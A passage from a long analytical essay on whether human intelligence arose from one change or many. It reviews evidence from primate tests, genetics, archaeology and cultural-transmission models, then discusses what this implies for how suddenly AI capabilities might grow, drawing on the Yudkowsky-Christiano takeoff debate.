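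The tests may not be very sensitive, either. Later studies that gave versions of them to other animals include *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* and *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*. If the tests hardly distinguish baboons from chimpanzees, which have far larger brains, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence that their general abilities are equal. Both the children and the apes were also tested by a human, which could have favored the children. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies of the social tasks found no significant effect from using a human instead of another ape, and that the children were shyer than the apes with new people and objects.

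### One mutation for grammar

The linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick hold the most literal version of the single-cause theory. They think that the core of human language is one operation, called Merge, and that it arose in a single step. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* defines Merge as combining two elements into a set. For example, Merge combines "the" and "apples" into {the, apples}. It can then combine that set with "ate" to make {ate, {the, apples}}, and so on without limit. Chomsky and Berwick regard language as primarily an instrument of thought and only secondarily a means of communication, so a person who had Merge could have benefited from it even if nobody else had it.

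In *Why Only Us* (2016), Berwick and Chomsky give two arguments that Merge arose in a single step. First, they argue that Merge can't exist in partial form, because an operation either can apply to its own output or can't, and "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield". Second, they place the origin of Merge after our species appeared but before humans left Africa, a period of perhaps 100,000 years, which they consider too short for several mutations to arise and spread.

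Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, reply that the first argument confuses two levels of description. Merge describes what the mind computes, and we can't infer from that how neurons carry out the computation or how many genes were needed to build them. They write that the same reasoning would imply that counting and walking on two legs each came from a single mutation, since it is hard to imagine half of either. They know of no case in which one mutation produced a new behaviour.

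Martins and Boeckx also sketch how Merge could have evolved in two stages. External Merge joins two separate items, as in "the" and "book". Internal Merge takes an item from inside a phrase and joins it to the whole phrase, as when "what" moves to the front of a question. They link external Merge to dependencies nested inside one another, as in "the cat the dog chased escaped", and internal Merge to dependencies that cross, as in some Swiss German sentences. Crossed dependencies take more memory to process, so the ability to handle them might have come later.

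In reply, Berwick and Chomsky (2019) point out in *All or nothing* that each of these operations is Merge with an added condition, either that the two items are separate or that one contains the other. Plain Merge is therefore simpler than either, and a theory in which the two more complicated versions came first needs good evidence. They also note that internal Merge produces nested dependencies in sentences as ordinary as "where are you going". This seems an effective answer to the two-stage proposal. But Berwick and Chomsky also agree, and say they never denied, that a simple operation need not have a simple evolutionary history. They therefore can't infer a single mutation from the simplicity of Merge.

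They also agree that many evolutionary steps came before Merge. This makes their theory closer to the missing-gear account than it first appears, because Merge would have been useful only to a creature that already had concepts to combine. *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* questions whether Merge is one thing. Joining items in pairs, applying the operation repeatedly and moving items within a sentence are separable properties of grammar, and calling them all Merge does not show that they evolved together. *Language Did Not Spring Forth 100,000 Years Ago* (Lieberman, 2015) rejects the whole approach and argues that language evolved over millions of years, mainly for communication.

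### One large mutation or several small ones?

de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, tested the argument about time. They accepted Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions and asked how likely one big mutation was compared with several smaller ones. The size of a mutation here means its advantage, s. If people without the mutation have on average one surviving child each, people with it have 1 + s, so s = 1 means twice as many children.

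For a mutation to become universal, it first has to occur and then has to spread. Most new mutations disappear by chance even when they are helpful, because the first carrier may die young or fail to pass them on. In a population of at least a thousand or so, the chance that a helpful mutation spreads to everyone is close to

chance of spreading = 1 − e^(−2s/(2 + s))

This formula favours large mutations. If it were the only consideration, Berwick and Chomsky would have a reasonable case, since one highly advantageous mutation would also have had plenty of time to spread.

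But large helpful mutations are very rare. An animal that has survived millions of years of selection already works well, so few changes improve it and hardly any improve it greatly. Using a standard result from the statistics of extreme values, de Boer and colleagues assume that

share of helpful mutations with an advantage of at least s = e^(−30s)

The two formulas together give the following figures.

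| Advantage (s) | Share of helpful mutations at least this large | Chance that a mutation of this size spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 0.25% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 3 million | 33% |
| 1 | 1 in 10 trillion | 49% |

A mutation with s = 1 is about five times as likely to spread as one with s = 0.1, but hundreds of billions of times less likely to occur. Several small mutations can also spread through a population during the same period. If one of them dies out, another with a similar effect will probably arise later, but a unique large mutation will not recur if it is lost.

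De Boer and colleagues then simulated a population of 1,500 that gained successful mutations until their combined advantage reached 1. The formulas imply that an average successful mutation adds about 0.065, so reaching 1 would take around sixteen. Nearly every run included at least one mutation with a fairly large advantage, between 0.1 and 0.4. The most likely history was therefore a moderate number of mutations, some much more important than others.

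The number 30 in the second formula is uncertain because it comes from a small set of experiments on viruses. Those experiments suggested a value between 37 and 53, but de Boer and colleagues chose 30 to avoid underestimating how common large mutations are. Even a value of 10 would leave only one helpful mutation in 22,000 with an advantage of 1 or more, so the conclusion does not depend much on the exact figure. It does depend on large mutations becoming rare as quickly as this kind of curve implies, which nobody has measured in humans.

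The model also assumes that a large change in ability immediately brings an equally large advantage. Suppose that Merge gave the first person who had it an advantage of only 0.1, and that its full value appeared thousands of years later, after people had found more uses for it. A single mutation with that initial advantage would be unremarkable. The calculation therefore counts strongly against a single mutation that was enormously valuable from the start, which de Boer and colleagues believe Berwick and Chomsky's account requires. It counts much less against a mutation whose advantage was modest at first but whose eventual consequences were large.

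### Genes that differ in humans

Geneticists have identified several changes that could have contributed to brain size or language. The best candidate for a single change with a large effect on the brain is in ARHGAP11B, a gene that only humans have. It began about five million years ago as an incomplete copy of an older gene. When Florio and colleagues (2015) added it to the brains of mouse embryos, progenitor cells multiplied and some of the normally smooth brains developed folds. A year later they traced the effect on progenitors to one changed letter of DNA, which alters how cells read the gene. Without that change, the gene did not make progenitors multiply.

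Experiments on this gene have also come fairly close to an ablation. Fischer and colleagues (2022) used organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Blocking ARHGAP11B in human organoids reduced the number of one important type of progenitor to about the level in chimpanzees, and adding the gene to chimpanzee organoids roughly doubled the number. This is strong evidence that the gene affects how many progenitors form, but organoids can't show what a person without it would be able to do.

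Fiddes and colleagues (2018) studied another example, the NOTCH2NL genes, which are partial copies of an older gene and became active three or four million years ago. These genes delay progenitors from turning into neurons, which gives the progenitors more time to multiply. People who lack the stretch of chromosome that contains these genes often have unusually small heads, and people with an extra copy often have large ones, though other genes in the same stretch may be partly responsible. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor to anthropoid brain expansion* proposes another main cause, an increase in the number of copies of the DUF1220 protein segment. Any or all of these changes might have made the brain larger.

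FOXP2 was for years the best-known candidate for a language gene. Researchers discovered its importance by studying a British family in which about half the members had inherited a damaged copy and had severe difficulty with speech. The human version of the protein differs from the chimpanzee version in two places. In 2002, geneticists reported signs that the human version had spread rapidly through our species within the last 200,000 years, which would have fitted a sudden origin of language. But Neanderthals turned out to have the same two changes. In *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*, Atkinson and colleagues (2018) looked for the rapid spread in a much larger and more varied sample and did not find it. The earlier result seems to have come from studying a small group that included few Africans. People need a working copy of FOXP2 to speak normally,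 but that does not mean a change in the gene gave humans speech.

A more recent candidate, NOVA1, does differ between us and Neanderthals. It helps brain cells process genetic messages, and almost all living people have a version that differs by one amino acid, a single link in the protein, from the version in Neanderthals and other mammals. Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, gave mice the human version. Pups separated from their mothers called differently, and so did adult males calling to females. This shows that one small change can affect vocal behaviour, but mouse calls have no grammar, so the experiment does not test Merge.

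These genes are a tiny sample of the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes. The first comparison, in 2005, found about 35 million single-letter differences and another 5 million places where one species had gained or lost DNA. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo et al., 2025) filled in long repetitive stretches that earlier methods could not read, and found that between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape genome, depending on the species, does not line up neatly with its counterpart in another. Most of these differences probably have little or no effect, so we can't infer from the total how many mattered for intelligence. But the newly readable regions are full of duplicated DNA, the kind of sequence that gave rise to both ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL, and may well contain more genes like them.

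## Whether human abilities appeared together: archaeology and culture

Brain and gene comparisons suggest possible causes of human abilities but are little help in dating when people began to use those abilities. To date their use, archaeologists depend on objects that happened to survive. If one change gave our ancestors many abilities at once, we might expect new kinds of tools, ornaments, trade and art to appear in the archaeological record at about the same time.

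### A revolution 50,000 years ago?

Many archaeologists once thought they had found a moment when human abilities appeared together. In Europe, sites from about 40,000 years ago onwards contain carved figures, cave paintings, jewellery, tools of bone and antler, and stone from distant sources. Older European sites have much less of this. These finds led to the "human revolution" theory, which holds that modern behaviour arose suddenly and almost everywhere between 40,000 and 50,000 years ago, perhaps because the brain was reorganised and language began. Richard Klein, an archaeologist at Stanford University, became its best-known defender. In a proposal very close to the one-algorithm account, he argued that a mutation in Africa about 50,000 years ago changed how the brain worked without changing the shape of the skull, which would explain why the fossils show no sign of it.

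In *The revolution that wasn't*, McBrearty and Brooks (2000) argued that the change looked sudden because researchers had looked mostly at Europe. Our species evolved in Africa and brought its habits to Europe late. Similarly, if settlers brought ploughs, books and clocks to an island, all three would appear in its soil at once, even though people elsewhere had invented them thousands of years apart. In Africa, McBrearty and Brooks found many parts of the supposed revolution tens of thousands of years before its supposed date, at sites widely separated in place and time.

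Later finds have made the spread wider still. The table gives some of the earliest evidence for five of the behaviours in dispute.

| Behaviour | Early evidence | Approximate age |
|---|---|---|
| Hafting (fixing stone tools to handles) | Stone points that may have tipped spears, Kathu Pan, South Africa | 500,000 years, disputed |
| Pigment | Pieces of ochre, a red or yellow mineral, at a few African sites | 330,000 to 500,000 years; a regular habit from about 160,000 |
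| Long-distance transport or exchange | Obsidian (volcanic glass) carried tens of kilometres to Olorgesailie, Kenya | 300,000 years |
| Ornaments | Shell beads, Bizmoune Cave, Morocco | 142,000 years or more |
| Figurative art | Cave painting of a pig with human-like figures, Sulawesi, Indonesia | 51,000 years or more |

Only the last of these comes anywhere near Klein's date, and about 450,000 years separate it from the first.

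Supporters of the revolution can reply that what matters is when a behaviour became routine, not when somebody first did it. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare quotes the claim that only sites less than 40,000 years old routinely show the ingenuity, social life and beliefs of recent hunter-gatherers. On this view, anyone claiming art before 50,000 years ago must produce fairly large numbers of clearly patterned objects from deep, sealed layers. That is a reasonable guard against reading too much into a single scratched stone, but it is the wrong standard for dating an ability. A behaviour can be rare because few people are capable of it or because few have any use for it, and one well-dated necklace is enough to show that somebody could make one.

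It is also hard to see how a language ability that arose from a mutation as late as 50,000 years ago could have reached everyone. *What is human language, when did it evolve and why should we care?* points out that people had spread from Africa to other parts of the world by about 70,000 years ago. The behaviours were not confined to our species either. American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* cites pigments, pierced beads and burials associated with Neanderthals as evidence against a package of behaviours unique to modern humans.

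McBrearty and Brooks suggested that people in Africa assembled the package gradually. Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed the African finds region by region and rejected the gradual version too. Many innovations appeared in different regions at different times and lasted for different periods, and there were long stretches when little changed. Scerri and Will conclude that people across Africa had similar mental capacities but used them differently, depending largely on population size and how well groups were connected. They find no threshold at which the whole package arrived, and they consider the idea of a package obsolete.

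### What an object can date

An object shows that an ability existed by a certain date, but the ability may be much older. A future archaeologist who dug up rubbish tips from 1700 and 2000 would find plastics, engines and computer chips only in the second. That change would be greater than any in the Stone Age, but it could be explained without a mutation.

Poor preservation makes the dates less certain. Wood, skins, string and body paint rarely survive, and speech and song leave no remains. In *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, Key (2026) warns that sites very rarely capture the true beginning of anything. The oldest known flaked stone tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, are 3.3 million years old, but a statistical estimate based on the spacing of early sites puts the start of flaking at about 3.9 million years ago. New finds can also quickly push back the earliest known date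 for ornaments. The Conversation's *What excavated beads tell us about the when and where of human evolution* listed 75,000-year-old shell beads from Blombos Cave in South Africa among the earliest known ornaments, but the Moroccan beads are nearly twice that age. *A Review of Shells as Personal Ornamentation during the African Middle Stone Age* notes that natural processes also make holes in shells, so a pierced shell may not be a bead.

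These gaps weaken the case against a revolution as well as the case for one. If five abilities had appeared together 600,000 years ago, their earliest known traces could still differ in age by hundreds of thousands of years, just because of which evidence happened to survive. The finds rule out a sudden arrival of all these behaviours 50,000 years ago, but they can't rule out an earlier one whose effects took a long time to show.

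### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Stone survives better than almost any other material people used, so it offers a longer and more even record. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) used this record to look for the start of cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. They counted the steps needed to make published examples of tools from the past 3.3 million years. A sharpened flake from Ethiopia, 2.6 million years old, took three steps, according to Scientific American.

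To estimate how many steps someone could manage without inherited knowledge, they counted the steps in tools used by chimpanzees and other primates, in tools made by people with no experience of stone-working, and in the results of striking off flakes at random. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that until about 1.8 million years ago, toolmakers used 1 to 6 steps, which was within the range of these baselines. From then until about 600,000 years ago, they used 4 to 7, with the top of that range slightly above the baselines. After that, the number rose quickly to between 5 and 18.

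An 18-step tool is hard to explain unless its maker learned from people who had learned from others. So cumulative culture probably began more than half a million years before Klein's revolution, and possibly before our ancestors separated from those of the Neanderthals. Other abilities appear in the same broad period. According to Key, the first certain use of fire dates to about 780,000 years ago, wooden structures, digging sticks and spears to at least 400,000, and Levallois flaking to about 300,000. In Levallois flaking, the maker shapes a stone so that the next blow removes a planned flake.

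This is the best archaeological evidence that abilities appeared together, but "together" here means within a period of nearly 500,000 years, or about 20,000 generations. That is short compared with the 3.3 million years of toolmaking, but far longer than a single helpful mutation takes to spread.

The step count also covers only one craft. People who made simple stone tools may have had complicated ways of preparing plants or working wood. *The mystery of language evolution* argues, conversely, that even quite complex stone tools need not imply a modern mind. It treats the pattern of innovation as better evidence, and finds no sign until very recently of the continual improvement typical of people today. But if Scerri and Will are right that population size and contact between groups are important, continual improvement could have begun late for reasons unrelated to the brain.

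Preserving a skill is also easier than improving it. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examined the dates of African sites with Oldowan tools, which are simple flakes and cores. It found no gap long enough to suggest that the knowledge had been lost. Simple flaking might also be easy enough to reinvent, but either way people made these tools for over a million years with only modest improvement.

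### The latest date for language

Geneticists can estimate when populations separated, which sets a minimum age for any ability that all living people share. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues applied this reasoning to language in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population 135 thousand years ago* (2025). The earliest known split among living human populations separated the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa from everyone else's. Both branches have full languages with the same basic kinds of structure. Miyagawa and colleagues argue that if the capacity for language had arisen after the split, we would expect to find some people who lack it or who communicate in a fundamentally different way.

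Miyagawa and colleagues collected 15 genetic studies, published between 2007 and 2023, that estimated when the split took place. Nine used whole genomes, three used the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son, and three used mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child. The estimates ranged from 53,000 to 210,000 years ago. Using medians, Miyagawa and colleagues dated the split to about 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000 years.

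The branches sometimes interbred after they separated, so a very useful later mutation might have crossed from one to the other, which the argument assumes was impossible. The mutation would then have had to reach every population, which is less plausible the later it arose. The date of the split is therefore good evidence against a language mutation 50,000 years ago, but weaker evidence against one that arose soon after the split.

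Miyagawa and colleagues also suggest that language triggered the engraved patterns, pierced shells and regular use of pigment that became widespread about 100,000 years ago. This part of their argument is much weaker, because 135,000 years ago is only the latest likely date for language, which may be far older. Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argue that something like modern speech goes back about half a million years, to the common ancestor of modern humans and Neanderthals. If so, people talked for some 400,000 years before these customs became common, and language alone is very unlikely to have caused them.

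The same reasoning applies to abilities much newer than language. Children from every living population can learn algebra or chemistry, so the capacity to learn these subjects probably also existed before the split, even though nobody did any chemistry until well over 100,000 years later.

### Skills that nobody could invent alone

People began farming only in the last 12,000 years or so, independently in several parts of the world. Modern science and engineering are a few centuries old. Humans have kept evolving in that time. Key, for example, mentions the spread of adult milk digestion among herding peoples. But no known genetic change explains why hunter-gatherers began to plant crops, or why their descendants built steam engines. Most of the breadth we notice when we compare human abilities with those of chimpanzees is therefore learned.

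Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that individual humans are not very good at solving even basic survival problems without know-how passed down from others. His examples include the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. Local people lived partly on nardoo, a fern whose spore cases are harmful unless prepared properly. The explorers ate it without following the full procedure, grew weaker, and most of them died. They had the same kind of brain as the local people but didn't know the full preparation method, which nobody could easily have worked out while starving.

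Other animals also learn from one another. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) cites 39 chimpanzee traditions, such as ways of using tools or grooming, that are common in some groups and absent in others. But a clever chimpanzee could probably have invented any one of them on its own. *The origins of human cumulative culture* finds no evidence so far that chimpanzees have built up anything more complicated than tools with three parts.

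### The arithmetic of copying

A popular explanation for this difference is that humans copy more accurately. Suppose that one person invents a skill and teaches it to a second, who teaches a third, and so on, and that each attempt succeeds with probability p. The chain ends at the first failure. The average number of people who ever have the skill, counting the inventor, is

expected chain length = 1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1 / (1 − p)

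If p is 0.90, the chain has 10 people on average. Raising p to 0.95 halves the rate of failure, which doubles the average to 20 people. At 0.99, the average is 100. The longer a skill survives, the more chances people have to improve it or combine it with something else.

Lewis and Laland used a simulation to see whether longer-lived skills would lead to cumulative culture. Their imaginary population began with two simple skills out of a possible ten. At each step, the population either invented another of the simple skills, combined two existing skills, modified one, or lost one. After 5,000 steps, they measured how many skills remained and how complex and useful these were. They repeated this with many rates for the four events.

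The rate of loss, which represented inaccurate copying, mattered most and alone accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in the overall measure of cumulative culture. Combination accounted for 30 per cent, modification for about 10 per cent, and new invention had no significant effect. Culture built up only when losses made up half of all events or fewer, and it improved greatly as that share fell from 50 to 40 per cent.

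The threshold fell at one half because each event either added a skill or removed one, so a population in which most events were losses was bound to run out of skills. Lewis and Laland recognised that this set-up could exaggerate the importance of loss, and ran a second set of simulations in which the four rates varied independently. Loss was still the most important. But they note that nobody has measured how accurately different species copy, so we don't know whether humans and chimpanzees fall on opposite sides of any real threshold.

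The chain calculation has another gap, which is that it concerns one skill at a time. Some skills are much easier to copy than others, so the point at which a skill starts to last will differ from one to the next. To see the effect, suppose that a learner gets each step of a skill right with probability q, that all k steps have to be right, and that everyone who knows the skill teaches two people. On average, the number of people who know it will hold steady or grow only if

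2 × qᵏ ≥ 1

| Chance of copying one step correctly | Longest skill the group can keep |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 13 steps |
| 98% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 68 steps |

In this illustrative example, one fairly small improvement could make many skills possible. Raising accuracy from 95 to 98 per cent would let a group keep skills of up to 34 steps instead of 13, whether these involved boats, medicines or traps, because the formula takes no account of what the steps are for. The limit rises smoothly with accuracy, so there is no sudden jump. The gain would also take time to appear, because the first generation of better copyists would know hardly more than their parents did, and someone would still have to invent every one of the longer skills. A single cause might therefore have very broad effects, even though the abilities themselves arrived over thousands of generations.

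That delay is a problem because natural selection can't favour a trait for what it will do in the distant future. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, modelled the evolution of brains and learning. When most individuals in the model already learned from others, cumulative culture evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying accuracy exceeded 85 per cent. When nearly all began by learning alone, the accuracy needed was close to 100 per cent, though the model was deliberately biased against social learning. Accurate copying was of little use to individuals with few skilled neighbours to copy.

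Human copying may not have improved through a single change, either. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists several improvements that probably had a genetic basis, including the ability to attend to the same thing as someone else, understand what others are thinking, tolerate company, and speak. Later improvements were cultural. People simplified difficult procedures, discovered general principles that made details easier to remember, and taught more deliberately, until the Industrial Revolution led to compulsory schooling.

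Truskanov and Prat, in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world*, question whether exact copying was the important trait. Conditions change, and a learner who reproduces a teacher's every movement may fail when the wood is harder or the river is higher. They argue that learners who combine copying with trial and error may preserve the skill more reliably. If they are right, good cultural learning already includes some ability to solve problems independently.

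### Individual inventors and Tallinn's puzzle

The cultural account has to explain why individual humans can do things no ape has come close to doing. Isaac Newton did much of his early work on calculus, light and gravity within a couple of years, mostly alone. Cultural accumulation is far too slow to explain how one person did so much in that time, so it seems an individual human must be a much better reasoner than an ape.

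Part of the answer is that Newton inherited centuries of mathematics. Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus independently at almost the same time, which would be an odd coincidence if the discovery had depended mostly on genius and very little on existing knowledge. Lewis and Laland similarly cite historians who criticise the "myth of the heroic inventor", although their simulation can't test it, because they didn't allow anyone to invent a complex skill from scratch. But Newton also had to be able to understand the mathematics he inherited. Apes raised among people have been surrounded by human knowledge too, and they absorbed only a little of it.

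Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on the dangers of AI, raised a related puzzle in an online discussion in 2021. He noted that the ability to reason generally and the ability to support cultural evolution seem to have emerged in humans at nearly the same time. If they are separate abilities, this coincidence needs explaining. He added that Yudkowsky considers reasoning much more important, and that the outsized contributions of individual scientists and inventors seem to support this view.

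One reply, which a participant in the discussion credited to the physicist David Deutsch, is that copying and reasoning are the same ability. To copy what someone is doing, you must work out what they are trying to do, and that takes reasoning. This fits mathematics well, since a pupil who memorises a proof without understanding it can't use it elsewhere, but it fits simpler crafts less well. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* describes experiments in which chains of volunteers passed on and modified things like paper aeroplanes and baskets. Improvement was more likely when people could teach or talk, but in some experiments copying successful examples selectively was enough, even when nobody understood why the improved version worked.

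Another reply is that reasoning and culture drove each other. Being told which explanation is right helps people more if they can consider many, and drawing on other people's experience gives them more to reason about. On this account, the two would rise together even though they are different things and no single change started both. Key describes such feedback throughout human evolution, for example between toolmaking and the brain areas that control it, and says that in several cases nobody can yet tell which came first.

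Reasoning and accumulated knowledge may also have appeared less closely together than the evidence suggests. We know about reasoning in the distant past mainly from its products, and a complicated tool is evidence of both. A brilliant person living 900,000 years ago in a group that forgot most of its discoveries might have left only ordinary hand-axes. Comparisons with living apes suggest that some of the reasoning did come first. Chimpanzees did about as well as two-year-old children on Herrmann and colleagues' physical tasks, so our common ancestor probably had a fair amount of practical reasoning millions of years before anyone made an 18-step tool.

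## Whether the evolutionary case carries over to AI

Whatever separated humans from other apes happened within a few million years, a short time in evolution. Many writers infer from this that AI may go through something similar. Their reasoning has five steps.

1. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor only a few million years ago.
2. Humans now do a vast range of things that chimpanzees can't do, and natural selection never prepared them for most of these.
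3. Natural selection adds new genes slowly, so there can't be very many inherited differences between the two kinds of mind.
4. A small change to the design of a capable mind can therefore bring a vast gain in many fields.
5. AI developers are also searching for designs of minds, so they may come across a change like this.

In his 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky used the example of a nuclear power plant. Building one requires physics, chemistry, metallurgy and more, and no animal could have evolved a separate talent for each of these before any power plant existed. Natural selection had shaped human brains for chipping hand-axes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans, yet those brains were good enough to build a nuclear plant once people had added some learned methods. He concluded that there are places in the space of designs where you "move a bump and get a lump of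 capability out the other side".

Nobody in this debate disputes the first two steps. The third is weaker than it looks, because nobody knows how many of the millions of genetic differences affect the mind, and a small change in DNA can produce a large change in the brain. If the important difference was the tripling of neurons, the closest equivalent in AI would be a model three times the size, and developers routinely make such increases without changing the algorithm.

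Yudkowsky granted that AI might take a different path from human evolution, because gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network by many small corrections, can memorise shallow patterns from enormous amounts of data. In 2021 he thought that GPT-3 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games, were already broad in a way, but less deep than a chimpanzee. He claimed only that designs with human breadth exist and that developers may find one.

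### What natural selection rewarded

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* offers another explanation of the human case. A chimpanzee's survival depends only slightly on the skills that later made humans so successful, such as making technology and accumulating knowledge. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at these skills, but natural selection did not favour those changes. Teaching the next generation, for example, helps the group but hardly helps the teacher. Once circumstances led natural selection to favour such skills, they could improve very quickly.

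Unlike natural selection, developers reward usefulness throughout AI development. If a simple change would make a weak AI much more useful, they will probably adopt it while AI is still weak. Christiano therefore expects AI well below human level to be useful already, and expects its usefulness to grow fairly smoothly. He can accept that a small change to an ape brought a vast gain, but he denies that developers will leave such a change unused for as long as natural selection did.

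Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees are nearly useless because their minds aren't general, not because natural selection failed to reward usefulness. He also objected that a difference between evolution and engineering doesn't show that engineering progress will be smooth. He roughly estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's "tech" but less than 10 per cent of the human impact on the world, so an almost complete design can be worth very little. AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, likewise added only a little to earlier AI techniques but broke the trend of progress in computer Go.

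Yudkowsky is right that Christiano's argument removes evidence for a sudden gain without supplying evidence against one. But AI Impacts found that large jumps are rare in other technologies, which does support Christiano's view. If human evolution is no longer a reason to treat intelligence as an exception, it is reasonable to start by expecting large jumps to be rare in AI too.

### Could developers overlook a simple change?

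In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo divided Christiano's argument into two claims and gave each a rough probability. He gave a 50 per cent chance that there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 per cent chance that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. On this reading, Christiano's argument needs both claims to be true, and if they are independent, the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.3 = 15 per cent. Ngo nevertheless moved only slightly towards expecting a very sudden gain, because he considered the argument speculative and the two claims a small part of the subject.

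Ngo used "a simple change" to mean one that moderately strong selection for culture could achieve in perhaps 100,000 years. He imagined people breeding monkeys over many generations, always choosing those that seemed to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. If Christiano is right, the monkeys should improve much more steadily than our ancestors did. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking they would not.

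The answer depends partly on why other animals have so little culture. Ngo considered three explanations.

| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's probability that this is the main reason | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| It is of little use to them, because their other abilities are too weak | 40% | A skill may suddenly become valuable once others are good enough |
| It would be useful, but natural selection did not directly favour it | 45% | Developers who reward usefulness can avoid a sudden jump |
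| It is too complex for them to acquire | 15% | Developers may add a skill quickly once the AI has the skills it depends on |

Only the second explanation favours Christiano. It has to account for the many animals that help their relatives even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. If natural selection can favour such help, it could also have favoured simple language among close kin. Ngo still rated this explanation highest because he found it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection would give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

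Ngo's doubts about developers came partly from history. AI researchers dismissed the potential of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in their book *Perceptrons*. Ngo also suspected that scientists who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted how much it could help chimpanzees. Developers now leave most of a network's internal design to the training process, so they may not notice what is missing. They may also train a system on whatever is easy to measure and hope that broader skills follow, as happened with GPT-3.

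More computing power could make an overlooked idea matter more. Suppose a new method adds 10 points to a test score on a small computer and 40 on a large one. Researchers who find it early will see the gain grow as computers improve, while those who find it ten years later will see all 40 points at once. But if the method helps less on larger computers, a late discovery will cause a smaller jump. Ngo guessed that more computing power used to reduce the value of new ideas, when programs relied on human knowledge of each field, and that it now increases their value.

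Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that developers select AI systems for usefulness, whereas natural selection did not select animals for intelligence or culture. He argued that usefulness would therefore grow gradually even if developers were bad at finding improvements. Shah gave the example of a physicist who takes up abstract algebra for a project on relativity and learns it much faster than a beginner would. Someone who tested only algebra would see a sudden leap, but the physicist's ability in physics, the aim of the study, would have improved steadily.

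Shah's point is persuasive about overall usefulness but less so about breadth, because general capability includes tasks nobody optimised for. On those tasks, developers are in much the same position as natural selection. Christiano himself notes that features of a technology often change rapidly when nobody is optimising them. A company that trains a model for conversation and programming might see steady progress at both, yet find that a new version is suddenly good at planning chemistry experiments.

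### The part luck may have played

The inference to AI also assumes that human intelligence did not require extraordinary luck. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) explains why our own existence is poor evidence for this. Brains might be able to improve by small steps all the way to human intelligence, so that most planets with life eventually produce it. Or workable designs might be so rare that only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. Either way, anyone who asks how likely intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it did.

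With enough planets, some ape-like lineage could go through a long run of very unlikely mutations, and its descendants might mistake this for the ordinary course of evolution. This possibility weakens the claims that the final change was small and that developers are likely to find it, but not the claim that a mind of human breadth is possible.

Philosophers disagree about what our existence implies about how easily intelligence evolves. Suppose that a billion planets have life, and that intelligence evolves on either one in ten of them or one in a million, with both possibilities equally likely at first. There would be 100 million civilisations in the first case and 1,000 in the second. Under the self-indication assumption, we should favour a possibility in proportion to the number of observers like us it contains, which makes the first case 100,000 times as likely. Under the self-sampling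 assumption, we should reason as if we were a random choice from the observers who actually exist. Both cases contain civilisations, so our existence leaves the odds even. Shulman and Bostrom note that the self-indication assumption supports the view that intelligence evolves easily almost before anyone looks at the evidence, which some people find objectionable.

Other clever animals are useful evidence even under the self-sampling assumption, because a civilisation will always find that its own ancestors became intelligent but won't necessarily find that other lineages did too. In a set of slides, Carl Shulman points out that octopuses, crows and elephants became fairly intelligent on separate branches from a flatworm-like ancestor. So reaching their level probably didn't take a very unlikely event after the branches separated. But they all inherited an ancient nervous system, which could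 have been the unlikely part. The extinction of the large dinosaurs may also have given crows, elephants and humans their opportunity to evolve intelligence. And because none of the other animals reached human intelligence, they provide little evidence about the change from ape to human, which matters most for the inference to AI.

Even if luck played little part, natural selection had far more trials than developers can run. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of animal brains in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations a second. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶. Engineers could avoid much of this work, since natural selection also improved traits such as immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

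The evolutionary search that turned an ape into a human covered far fewer individuals than have ever lived. Fewer than ten million people were alive at any time before farming, so even 300,000 generations would amount to at most three trillion individuals. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate that at least 10³⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. This suggests that evolution could improve an ape's mind without much searching, but only if our ancestors weren't exceptionally lucky. We can't judge how lucky they were by comparing them with another species, because no other species has made the same change.

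### Learning that dies with the learner

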